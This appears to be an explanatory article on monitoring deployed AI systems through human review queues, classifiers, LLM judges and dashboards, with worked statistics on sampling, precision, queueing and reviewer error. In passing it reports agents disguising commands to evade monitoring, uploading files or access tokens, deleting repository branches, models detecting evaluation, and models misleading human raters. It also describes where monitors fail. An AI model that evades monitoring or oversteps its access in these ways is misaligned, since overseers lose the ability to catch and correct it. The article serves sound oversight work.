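# Human review queues and after-the-fact dashboards for monitoring deployed AI systems

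## What monitoring a deployed AI system involves

Monitoring a deployed AI system means observing how it behaves in real use so that the operator can find and correct failures. A failure may be a wrong answer, an unauthorised action, help with a crime, or a service that stops responding. Organisations look for failures mainly by having people read selected cases from a list, called a review queue, and by using software to summarise logs of past events in a set of charts, called an after-the-fact dashboard. Both methods start from the session, which is one continuous use of the system, such as a conversation with a chatbot or a single task for an AI agent (a system that acts through other software, for example by sending e-mails or running code).

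Finding a failure and acting on it are separate jobs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, uses "monitor" to mean continuously observing a system against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a legal standard. It uses "intervene" to mean the action that follows, such as correcting an output, halting a process or retraining the system. Whoever intervenes needs to understand the system well enough to recognise a problem and have the power to change it, and an organisation can easily have one without the other.

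### Why testing before release is not enough

Most developers test a system before release, largely in controlled settings. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) explains why the results carry over imperfectly to real use. The report, also known as NIST AI 800-4, comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

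An AI system can produce different outputs from the same input. A language model usually picks each next word partly at random, and an agent given the same task twice may approach it differently the second time. One good result is therefore weak evidence about how often bad ones occur. If a failure occurs in 1 session in 100,000, a test of 10,000 sessions has about a 9.5% chance of including at least one example (1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000). The developer would need about 300,000 test sessions for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

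That calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that test sessions resemble real ones. Testers cannot anticipate everything users will try, and they often do not know who the users will be. One participant in the workshops behind the NIST report said that the stakes depend on whether children, doctors or offices are using the system. Rao and colleagues note that some models have been able to detect that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests than in deployment. If they do, a larger test of the same kind would not help much.

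Systems also change after launch, so test results become outdated and someone has to keep checking. The developer swaps in a new model, a vendor adds a feature, or people start using the product for something else. Drift is the general term for change over time in a system's inputs, its outputs or the relation between them. *AI Monitoring*, a blog post from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, gives an example from hospitals, where a model that its developers validated on last year's data may no longer suit this year's patients, even if its statistics look stable.

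### One session through both approaches

Suppose a bank's customer asks an AI assistant to move the date of a payment, and the assistant confirms the change without making it. The assistant's software logs the customer's messages, the replies, any calls to other programs, the time, the account and the model version. If the system is an agent, the full ordered record of what it saw and did during the task is called its trajectory.

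A person can read this session only if it is selected for review. A classifier (a program, often itself a language model, that sorts sessions into suspicious and harmless ones) may flag it as possibly needing attention. A fixed rule or a complaint from the customer can also flag it, or software may draw it at random. The session then waits in the review queue. A reviewer who gets to it reads the text, perhaps compares it with the bank's records, and either closes the case or escalates it to someone with the authority to act on it.

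The dashboard covers every session but uses very little of each. Overnight, a program goes through the log and extracts a few fields. It adds one to the day's count of sessions and includes this session's response time in an average. No software crashed, so the error count doesn't change. The customer, who believes the payment has moved, gave the assistant a thumbs-up, so the day's satisfaction score rises slightly. Replacing many records with one number is called aggregation. The thumbs-up is a proxy metric, a number that is easy to collect and stands in for the quality that matters. The false confirmation would show up on a chart only if somebody had thought to count something it affects, such as confirmations with no matching change in the bank's records.

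Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish two scales of oversight. "Real-time" oversight deals with single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. "Systemic" oversight often uses aggregate data over days or weeks and aims to prevent future harm, for instance by retraining a model that has drifted. A dashboard fits the systemic category well, but a review queue only partly fits the real-time one, because the reviewer usually reads the session after it has ended, when the bank may already have sent the payment.

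The balance between the two approaches varies by field. In health care, according to IHI, most organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews rather than automated dashboards, though this is based on the experience of one group of health-care leaders, not on a survey.

### How to describe a check that flags sessions

A check can miss a real failure or flag a harmless session. Four rates describe how well a check performs, and an example with small numbers helps distinguish them. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 sessions contain a failure, and a classifier flags 50 of the 1,000.

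| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 42 | 948 | 990 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

- The base rate is the share of all sessions in which the failure is present: 10 in 1,000, or 1%.
- Recall is the share of real failures that the check catches: 8 in 10, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are real failures: 8 in 50, or 16%.
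- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that the check flags by mistake: 42 in 990, or about 4.2%.

People often confuse the last two. The classifier's false-positive rate is only 4.2%, yet 42 of its 50 flags are wrong. Harmless sessions outnumber failures by 99 to 1, so flagging even a small share of them produces many false alarms.

Precision therefore depends on the base rate as well as on the classifier. Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate:

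precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

If the failure were ten times rarer, at 1 session in 1,000, the same classifier's precision would drop from 16% to just under 2%. Among 10,000 sessions there would again be 10 failures, and the classifier would again catch 8, but it would also flag about 424 harmless sessions. Reviewers would find that a much smaller share of the sessions in their queue were real failures, even though the classifier hadn't changed.

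IHI describes a real case in which a model had a respectable overall score but low precision. The model predicted which heart-failure patients would return to hospital, and it passed the usual threshold on the area under the curve, a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk. The hospital's oversight committee then asked how often the model was right when it flagged a patient as high-risk, and learned that it was wrong most of the time. IHI illustrates the problem with a care team that gets ten alerts in a week, finds that one or two are correct, and soon learns to ignore them.

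Accuracy would be even more misleading. The classifier in the table labels 956 of the 1,000 sessions correctly, or 95.6%, while a program that never flagged anything would score 99%.

In practice, an organisation can measure precision much more easily than recall. Reviewers learn the precision as they read the flagged sessions, but to know the recall, somebody must also know how many failures are in the sessions that nobody flagged. Rao and colleagues list the lack of such "ground truth" (a trustworthy record of which outputs were wrong) among the main barriers to monitoring. They quote Dolin and colleagues, who observe that after deployment, ground-truth labels are often late, costly or unavailable.

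### A running example

The following numbers are invented, and round to keep the arithmetic easy. An assistant handles 1,000,000 sessions a day. A certain serious failure occurs in 1 session in 100,000, or 10 sessions a day. The company's 50 reviewers each read 100 sessions a day, for a total of 5,000.

The reviewers see 0.5% of the traffic, and reading all of it at the same pace would take 10,000 people. The 10 daily failures make up 0.001% of the data in the charts, but they add up to 3,650 a year. They could do a great deal of harm if each one is, say, a false confirmation of a payment or dangerous medical advice.

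The example makes two simplifications. It keeps the failure rate constant, whereas real failures can come in bursts, for instance after an update. It also assumes that a sufficiently careful reader could in principle recognise each failure from a single session. Some failures only become visible across several sessions, and those are harder for either approach to catch.

### What practitioners find difficult

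Companies have few places to learn how others monitor deployed AI systems. The NIST report is the broadest recent attempt to collect practitioners' views. It draws on three online workshops held in April and May 2025: one with 33 specialists from US federal agencies, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 members of NIST's AI Consortium. (The report puts the total at over 250, although these figures add up to 216.) It also draws on a literature review that started with 23 papers and ended with 87, none later than June 2025. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme. The report lists difficulties that experts describe, but it does not measure how often monitoring fails, and its literature predates the agents of the past year.

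Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended
- operational: whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure
- human factors: whether outputs are of high quality and the system is transparent to people
- security: whether the system withstands attacks and misuse
- compliance: whether it follows the relevant laws and rules
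- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes human flourishing

They concede that the categories overlap. The bank's false confirmation is a functionality problem, but a customer who relied on it would probably call it a human-factors problem too. Operational monitoring is easy to chart because response times and outages are already numbers. It is much harder to tell whether an answer was good without reading it. Human factors took up a larger share of the remarks in the workshops than of the excerpts from the literature, where security had the larger share, and the authors suggest that human-factors monitoring is relatively underexplored.

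The report identifies one barrier as the difficulty of scaling human review as a product spreads. In the invented example, if sessions double and the company hires nobody, the share that reviewers read falls from 0.5% to 0.25%. Rao and colleagues quote Yampolskiy's warning that people may not keep up with the speed and complexity of live monitoring at scale. Participants also mentioned the cost of keeping a human in the loop and asked how to combine human annotation with a "model as a judge", a language model that grades an AI system's outputs. The report leaves open how to balance automated and human-validated monitoring.

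Privacy is a reason to limit human review, because people discuss their health, work and families with AI systems, and a reviewer who reads a session sees all of that. Pratt and Tanjaya point out that logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent. Promises to business customers can also prevent sharing. Removing names does not fully solve the problem, because timestamps and details of an agent's activity could still help an outsider identify the user. Tamkin and colleagues, who built Anthropic's usage-analysis tool Clio, describe a trade-off between privacy and granularity. A similar trade-off applies to review queues and dashboards. Reviewers need the actual words, while many dashboard charts need only counts, which reveal less about any one session.

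Monitoring also lacks standards. Workshop participants told NIST that it is often unclear what to monitor, how to monitor it, and what to do after detecting an anomaly. Morales and colleagues, cited in the report's review, warn that without standard metrics an organisation may measure performance misleadingly. Participants wanted agreed baselines, and thresholds at which a deviation would trigger a review or a correction. Logs can also be fragmented. Where a system runs across many machines and services, each may keep its own log, and engineers must piece together the record of a single session before anyone can read it or count it properly. NIST's summary, *New Report*, lists fragmented logging among its highlighted barriers, along with detecting drift.

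In the European Union, some companies will have to monitor their AI systems even if no such standards exist. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to follow a documented plan for collecting and analysing performance data throughout a system's lifetime. It also requires the Commission to issue guidance with a template for that plan by 2 September 2027. The article has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* postpones the rules that define high-risk systems and their requirements. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. The monitoring duty will therefore probably have little practical effect before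 those dates.

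## How sessions are selected for human review

In the running example, the company has to choose 5,000 of each day's million sessions for its reviewers. It can draw them at random, draw more heavily from some groups than from others (stratified sampling), let software flag them, or wait for users and staff to report them. Most companies would probably combine these methods. They differ in which failures reviewers see and in what the company can conclude when reviewers find nothing.

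### Random sampling

A random draw gives every session the same chance of review, so nobody has to guess in advance what a failure will look like. If failures occur at rate p and reviewers read n sessions, the chance that at least one of those sessions contains a failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Here 1 − p is the chance that a single session has no failures, and (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n sessions have none. With p = 1/100,000 and n = 5,000, the formula gives 4.9%. Reviewers would find a failure about once every 20 days, or about 18 of the 3,650 that would occur in a year.

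Random sampling is therefore a poor way to catch rare failures, but it lets the company put an upper limit on how common they are. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, written for medical researchers, derives this limit for a sample with no failures. The limit is the failure rate p at which a sample of n sessions would have only a 5% chance of containing no failures, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it means that after n reviews with no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

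In the running example, one day of review that finds no failures gives a ceiling of 3/5,000, or 0.06%, which is 600 failures a day, while the true number is 10. Thirty such days in a row would lower the ceiling to 20 a day, but only if the failure rate held steady all month, and an update on day 15 could easily change it.

The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they read. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a claim of "no adverse effects" to ask how thorough the search was and how many patients it covered. If reviewers recognise only half of the failures they read, 5,000 clean reviews count as only 2,500, and the ceiling on the failure rate doubles.

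Measuring a rate precisely requires reading far more sessions than showing that it is low does. *How many to sample?*, a set of guidelines for monitoring animal welfare, considers a bad outcome that occurs 1% of the time. An inspector who wants an expected 95% upper limit of 1.10% needs 29,799 observations. Reading that many sessions would take the company's 50 reviewers six days, and the failure in the example is a thousand times rarer than this outcome.

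### Stratified sampling

In stratified sampling, the company divides sessions into groups, called strata, and chooses how many to draw from each. Suppose 10,000 of the day's sessions involve a change to a payment, and 8 of the 10 daily failures occur in those sessions. The company gives half of its 5,000 reviews to payment sessions and spreads the other half over the remaining 990,000 sessions. Reviewers now read a quarter of the payment sessions and can expect to find two failures a day, compared with one every 20 days before.

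The sample no longer resembles the traffic, so the company has to correct for that when it estimates a total. Each payment session in the sample stands for 4 sessions, and each of the others stands for 396. To make this correction, the company must have recorded every session's chance of selection. *Harness-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark that compares the software in which language models run as agents. For each combination of model and software, it selected 80 runs for close annotation, 20 with full marks and 60 without, and recorded each run's stratum and chance of selection.

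*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a finer version that Pinterest uses daily in production. A post's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from the company's safety models. A language model then labels the selected posts, and Pinterest divides each post's contribution to the final estimate by its chance of selection. In three policy areas, adding the risk score multiplied the share of violating posts in the sample by 6.0 to 11.4. Pinterest was sampling images and videos, but the arithmetic would be the same for sessions with an AI assistant.

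Sampling suspicious cases too heavily can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, multiplying each post's chance of selection by its risk score reduced the uncertainty in the estimate by about 46%. Multiplying by the fourth power of the score made the uncertainty 2.9 times wider than with the plain score, because a few low-risk posts still turned out to be violations and each carried a very large weight. The payment example has the same problem, since a single failure found outside the payment sessions would add 396 to that day's estimate.

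The larger weakness is that someone has to know in advance where failures are likely. A failure outside the payment sessions now has about a 0.25% chance of review, half its chance under plain random sampling. *PinSieve* (2026), which describes a production system that triages content by quality, addresses the related problem of choosing examples for retraining. It reports that a representative random sample was a strong baseline and recommends adding targeted examples only under explicit guardrails.

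*Hodoscope* (2026) describes a way to choose what to review without specifying the failure in advance. The tool compares one group of agents with others and ranks highest the actions that are unusually common in that group. It also favours actions unlike those already on the list, so that a reviewer does not keep reading the same thing. In one test, the tool revealed a cluster of actions in which an agent exploited the saved history of a code repository. A company could compare sessions from before and after an update in the same way. A failure that was equally common in both groups would not stand out.

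### Rules and classifiers

Unlike sampling, software can check all million sessions. The simplest checks are fixed rules, such as a list of words or a comparison between two records. Matching confirmations against the bank's records would catch every false one, provided someone had thought to set up that check. Word lists are less exact and flag a lot of harmless text. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a study of how people treat chatbots, includes a blind human check of its own word-based flags. Precision was 16.4% for one category of the word list and 88.9% for a marker for apologies, though both figures come from small samples.

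A classifier can catch failures that no word list would match, but it can also raise more false alarms than reviewers have time to read. Suppose the company's classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It catches 9 of the day's 10 failures and also flags 1% of the 999,990 harmless sessions. The table shows the result, along with the effect of cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% without losing recall.

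| | False-positive rate 1% | False-positive rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures flagged | 9 | 9 |
| Harmless sessions flagged | about 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| Total flagged per day | about 10,009 | about 1,009 |
| Precision | 0.09% | 0.89% |
| Reviewers needed, at 100 sessions each | about 100 | about 10 |

If the classifier flags 1% of harmless sessions, the queue is twice what the company's 50 reviewers can read. If they read a random half of it, they would see four or five failures a day. At 0.1%, about ten reviewers can read every flag. Precision is below 1% at both rates, so a reviewer would typically read more than a hundred flagged sessions before reaching a real failure. For half of the flags to be real failures, the classifier could flag only about 1 in 111,000 harmless sessions.

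Although these precisions are low, a session flagged by even the weaker classifier is about 90 times more likely to contain a failure than one drawn at random. Precision would be far higher for a more common failure. Dobi and colleagues consider a violation that makes up 0.1% of views, a hundred times more common than the failure in the example. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, roughly half of the flags are correct.

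Cutting false alarms usually lowers recall somewhat, contrary to the assumption in the table. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses classifiers to decide whether it may take an action without asking the user. According to gu-log (2026), which summarises Anthropic's evaluation, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions, and the full pipeline wrongly flagged 0.4%. But the full pipeline missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, compared with 6.6% for the first stage.

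Those classifiers judge single actions before they happen, so their rates would not carry over directly to a review queue. If they did, the company in the example would get about 4,000 false flags a day instead of 85,000, and would miss one more failure a day. The extra miss would be worth accepting, because 50 reviewers could not read 85,000 false flags a day.

Flags are also a shaky basis for counting failures. In principle the company can correct for the classifier's errors. If q is the share of sessions flagged, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, the true failure rate is

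(q − f) / (r − f)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. With the exact values from the first column of the table, it correctly gives 10 failures a day. But if the company has measured the false-positive rate as 0.99% when it is really 1%, the formula gives about 122 failures a day. When failures are very rare, a tiny error in the false-positive rate makes the estimate wrong by more than the true number of failures.

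### Language models as judges

Many companies now use a language model as the classifier. The company describes the failure in ordinary prose, and the model grades the session. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) points out that most evaluations of these judges measure how often they agree with human ratings. Like accuracy, agreement can be high even if the judge misses most failures.

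Zhang and colleagues measured recall instead. They studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore and has a built-in automated judge that scores each conversation. Software generated test conversations with five to nine customer turns each, and people read the full transcripts. In one batch, the readers found 9 recurring problems, and the judge caught 2 of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, the readers confirmed 23 defects, and the judge flagged nothing.

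The main cause was how the developers had connected the parts. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. Of those notes, 114 described a problem with the shopping cart or with confirming an order. The scoring form had only three headings (intent, brand voice and personalisation), and 113 of the 114 ended up under "brand voice". The final pass-or-fail check did not use the scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a hard-coded rule.

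The figure of 0 out of 23 is evidence about a badly wired check, and much weaker evidence about what a language model can recognise. Sending every note to a reviewer might not have been practical either, because the judge wrote notes on 57% of conversations. Many of these were probably false alarms, although Zhang and colleagues did not measure the false-positive rate. When two people independently labelled 80 conversations of the same kind, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9.

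The judge did worst on defects that depend on several turns of the conversation. In one test scenario, a customer with dairy products in the cart mentions a dairy allergy and asks to confirm the order anyway. The final reply may look polite, and the danger is apparent only when the reply is compared with the cart. The test conversations contained more such cases than ordinary traffic would, so the judge's recall with real customers might be higher.

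OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 (a safety report that accompanies the model) describes a judge that monitors a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering, for deception. On conversations representative of production, the judge flagged about 4.8% of responses from the older model o3 and 2.1% of those from gpt-5-thinking. On a separate internal dataset, OpenAI estimated the judge's precision at 81% and its recall at 84%.

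Precision depends on how common deception was in the dataset, so the share of production flags that were correct may differ from 81%. If a tenth of the dataset's conversations were deceptive, the two figures imply a false-positive rate of about 2.2%, which could account for every flag on gpt-5-thinking. If deception was rarer, the implied false-positive rate is lower and more of the production flags were real. The drop from 4.8% to 2.1% is easier to interpret than either level if the monitor makes mistakes at a similar rate on both models.

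### OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that selects cases from its internal coding agents' work for human review. The monitor, at that time GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads each agent's full trajectory and chain of thought. It covers about 99.9% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic, and people review the more severe cases within 30 minutes. It has caught agents that disguised commands to get around monitoring and agents that tried to upload files to the public internet.

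IT Brief UK reports that in five months the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or about seven a day, which went to OpenAI's safety and security teams. Many came from OpenAI staff deliberately provoking the agents, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. An operator with a million sessions a day could easily staff a queue of that size, but the low number of alerts is reassuring only if the monitor misses few problems.

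OpenAI's main evidence on that point in March was that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees independently reported, along with others they had not. This is reassuring, but it does not measure recall, the share of all misbehavior that the monitor flags. Suppose the agents misbehave 100 times. Employees notice and report the 10 most blatant cases, and the monitor flags those 10 and 30 of the other 90. Its recall is 40%, even though it flagged every case that employees reported.

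The share of employee-reported failures that the monitor also flags would be a fair estimate of its recall only if employees were equally likely to notice failures that are easy and hard to detect. But a failure that is obvious to a busy engineer is likely to be obvious to a language model too, and one subtle enough to escape both appears in neither the employee reports nor the monitor's flags.

OpenAI later tested an improved version of the monitor more directly. Its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 reports recall of 100.0% and 99.1% on two sets of constructed sabotage attempts. On 21 real internal transcripts that staff had labelled as severity 3, on a scale from 0 to 4, the monitor gave a rating of 3 or higher 97.6% of the time. On 63 borderline cases the figure was 69%. The set of 21 is small and includes only transcripts that somebody had already found. Even a perfect score on it would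 be compatible with a miss rate of up to 13%, at 95% confidence.

The same system card includes an experiment on unanticipated failures. OpenAI removed the category covering a known failure from the monitor's instructions, then ran the monitor on that failure again. The monitor still rated 95% of severity 3 cases as at least a 2, but fewer than half as a 3. Since people mainly review levels 3 and 4, a new type of serious failure would more likely than not have stayed out of their queue. OpenAI says it is developing further stages to surface unusual cases with lower ratings. This experiment is probably the most useful of the published measurements, because it tests the monitor on a failure its instructions don't cover.

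A monitor inclined to misbehave might not flag misbehavior by agents that run on the same model. OpenAI runs several monitors on each trajectory, including older models, which should help if the models do not all miss the same problems.

### Reports from users and staff

People who use a system sometimes know things that the log doesn't show. A customer whose payment did not go through will find out when a late fee arrives, and her complaint may be the only reason a reviewer ever sees that session. Staff can also report problems. Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents overstepped. Past entries include an agent that deleted branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

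Reports arrive late, however, and many failures are never reported. The customer has no reason to complain until the fee appears, and someone who has persuaded the assistant to help with a fraud never has one. Dobi and colleagues observe that some Pinterest users were looking for the harmful content they found, so they do not report it. Across Pinterest's policy areas, the number of confirmed reports correlated only weakly with how much violating content people saw. A rise in reports may mean that there were more failures, or only that the report button became more prominent.

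Drug regulators have dealt with this problem for much longer. Doctors and patients voluntarily report suspected side effects, which helps regulators discover effects that trials missed. But as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains, regulatory guidance advises against using the rate of these reports to say how common a side effect is. OpenAI is similarly careful in the GPT-5.5 system card. It tests factual accuracy on conversations that users had flagged as wrong, and describes them as especially error-prone rather than representative of its traffic.

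A lack of user reports is just as hard to interpret. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where residents are asked about burglary and nobody reports one. If 99% of residents answered, burglary is probably rare, but if only 10% did, the result is much weaker evidence of that. An AI company seldom knows how many of its users would report a failure if they encountered one.

### Recording the route

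When a queue contains sessions from different routes, the company needs to know which route each session came from. One lesson in *PinSieve* is that a system's records must state how each label came about. Suppose the company uses the better classifier, reads all 1,009 flagged sessions, and fills the remaining 3,991 places at random from the unflagged sessions. On a typical day, its reviewers find 9 failures in these 5,000 sessions. Dividing 9 by 5,000 gives a failure rate of 0.18%, which is 180 times the true rate.

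The random part of the queue is also the company's only direct check on the classifier's recall. The classifier misses one failure a day among about 999,000 unflagged sessions. At 3,991 random reviews a day, reviewers would find one of these failures about every 250 days.

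## How reviewers work through the queue and when they escalate

Software or a supervisor sets the order of the queue. A reviewer then reads a session and labels it, for example as harmless, a minor breach of the rules or a serious failure. If the session is hard to judge, a second reviewer may give an opinion. Serious cases go to someone with the authority to act, who may correct a payment, suspend an account, withdraw a model or call the police.

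*Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI reviews violent content in ChatGPT. When software flags a message, trained staff read it along with the surrounding conversation and consider any pattern in the user's behavior over time. They can dismiss the case, lower its priority, ban the user or escalate it. A small share of cases gets a deeper investigation, in which staff rate the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and banned users can appeal. The company doesn't say how many cases reach each step or how long they wait.

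### How long cases wait

The length of a queue and the time that cases spend in it are linked by Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961:

cases waiting = arrival rate × average wait

Suppose the company in the running example uses its better classifier, which flags 1,009 sessions a day, and a session waits half a day on average. About 505 sessions are waiting at any moment. The law holds whatever order reviewers read the sessions in, as long as sessions leave the queue as fast as they arrive over the long run. A manager can also use it to find the average wait from the length of the queue. If 2,018 sessions are waiting, the average wait is two days, and the manager doesn't have to time any of them.

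OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents produces about seven moderate alerts a day, a comparatively light load for reviewers. If each alert waited 30 minutes, an average of 0.15 alerts would be waiting at any time, so the queue would be empty most of the time.

The company's weaker classifier flags 10,009 sessions a day, but the 50 reviewers read only 5,000, so the backlog grows by 5,009 a day. After 30 days it reaches about 150,000 cases, which would take another 30 days to clear even if no more arrived. If reviewers read in order of arrival, a session flagged on day 30 is read around day 60, and one flagged on day 60 is read around day 120. Little's law gives no fixed average wait here because the wait keeps growing.

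The reviewers might not notice much difference in their work, because they would still read 5,000 cases a day and find four or five real failures. But the failures would be older each week, and the bank customer whose payment never went through would have paid a late fee long before anyone read her session.

The company would eventually have to discard cases. If it closed every case left unread for seven days, the queue would level off at about 70,000 cases (10,009 × 7), and half of all flagged sessions would expire. Reading in order of arrival works badly under this rule, because reviewers would get to each case they read just before it expired. If they took the newest cases first, they would read just as many, most of them within a day.

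A review team that can only just keep up with its queue also recovers slowly from a surge. Suppose reviewers can handle 5,000 flags a day and 4,900 normally arrive. If a faulty update doubles the number of flags for one day, 4,800 cases are left over. Reviewers can clear only 100 of them a day on top of the normal load, so the backlog takes 48 days to clear.

A more precise classifier can reduce reviewers' workload without new staff. In early tests with partners, a classifier OpenAI built for images of child sexual abuse flagged 48% fewer images and detected the same number of abusive ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). A similar improvement would cut the company's 10,009 daily flags to about 5,200, but its backlog would still grow by about 200 cases a day.

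### Which case to read first

An overloaded company can find more failures with the same reviewers by having them read the most serious cases first. Suppose the weaker classifier also gives each session a risk score, and the 5,000 highest-scoring flags contain 8 of the 9 failures it catches. Reviewers who start at the top then see 8 failures a day instead of 4 or 5. Reordering would not help if the scores separated failures from false alarms no better than chance.

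A sensible order for the queue takes into account how likely a failure is, how much harm it could do, and how much of that harm a quick response could still prevent. A threat of violence tonight should come before a false payment confirmation, and a false confirmation for a payment due tomorrow should come before one for a payment due next month.

The drawback of reviewing by severity is that reviewers never reach the cases at the bottom of the queue, which tend to be of the same kinds every day. Reviewing in order of arrival misses about half the cases of each kind of failure, but reviewing by severity may miss every case of a kind that the classifier underrates, so reviewers never see the examples that would reveal the mistake. This danger seems real, since OpenAI's coding monitor underrated most of the serious cases of a failure that its instructions didn't mention.

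The company can limit the damage by having reviewers also read a random sample of low-ranked cases. If they spent 500 of their 5,000 daily reviews this way, they would read about 9% of the flags below the cutoff. They would then see a type of failure that produced one low-scoring case a day about once every 11 days.

### How often reviewers recognise a failure

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a simplified version of screening luggage at an airport. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when 1 in 10 did, and 30% when 1 in 100 did. One explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner.

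The effect also appears among experts at their normal work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's screening workload over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same mammograms in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

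Reviewers of AI sessions mostly read text and judge what it means, which is a different task from spotting an object in a picture. *Hacking the Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) studied a more similar task. Participants in a simulated office job handled 300 e-mails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up only 1% of the e-mails.

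Failures in the company's queue are rarer than the targets in any of these experiments. With the weaker classifier, fewer than 1 in 1,000 flagged sessions contains one, so reviewers might miss even more than 30% of failures. But they can usually go back to a case. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the low-prevalence effect largely disappeared when participants could correct their last answer, which suggests that many misses were hasty key presses. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) showed that people still missed many rare targets in harder images, even when they could correct their answers.

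When failures become rare, people can also change what they count as a failure. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari and colleagues (2018) had participants decide whether research proposals were ethical. As clearly unethical proposals became less common, participants began to reject ambiguous ones they would have accepted earlier. A review team could therefore miss well-hidden failures while escalating too many borderline cases.

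A reviewer often sees the classifier's score along with the session. The score can sway the verdict through automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read mammograms shown with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%.

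Reviewers in an overloaded queue may develop the opposite habit of distrusting flags, as the care team in IHI's example did, because almost every flag they read is a false alarm. A low score would probably still influence them, because it gives a busy reviewer a reason to close the case. A company can ask reviewers to record a first judgment before they see the score, but reviewers then lose a clue about where to look.

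Evidence from AI outputs is newer and more limited. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. People accepted wrong answers more often when the model had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people approve of. The increase was 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems. A false confirmation from a bank's assistant may similarly convince a reviewer who does not check the bank's records.

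Agent trajectories also take a long time to read. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) examined over 150 records of agents working in groups, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each. A reviewer with 100 cases in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes per case, which may be enough to read a short chat but not 15,000 lines.

People may do better when software narrows the search. *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* (Kale et al., 2025) tested monitors on agents that secretly pursued harmful side tasks. Sending people only the cases that a monitor had flagged raised the detection rate by about 15%, at a false-positive rate of 1%. None of these three studies measured people working through a live queue in which failures were as rare as in the running example. The older experiments therefore suggest that reviewers will miss a substantial share of failures,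 but they don't establish how large that share is.

### How much reviewers agree

When there is no ground truth, companies often give the same cases to two reviewers and compare their labels. The simple agreement rate overstates how reliable the reviewers are when failures are rare. Suppose two people read the same 1,000 sessions and each mark 10 as failures, but only 5 of those are the same. They agree on 990 sessions, or 99%, even though each reviewer missed half of the failures the other marked.

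Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected from two people who label at random at their usual rates, then

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In this example, p_e is 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.02%, and kappa is about 0.49.

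Two people labelled 80 conversations for Zhang and colleagues. One found 9 defective and the other found 15, so by the same formula their kappa could be no higher than 0.71, even if all 9 were among the 15. Cemri and colleagues report a kappa of 0.88 for their agent records, but their annotators had first discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Reviewers who must apply a brief written policy to unfamiliar cases would probably agree less.

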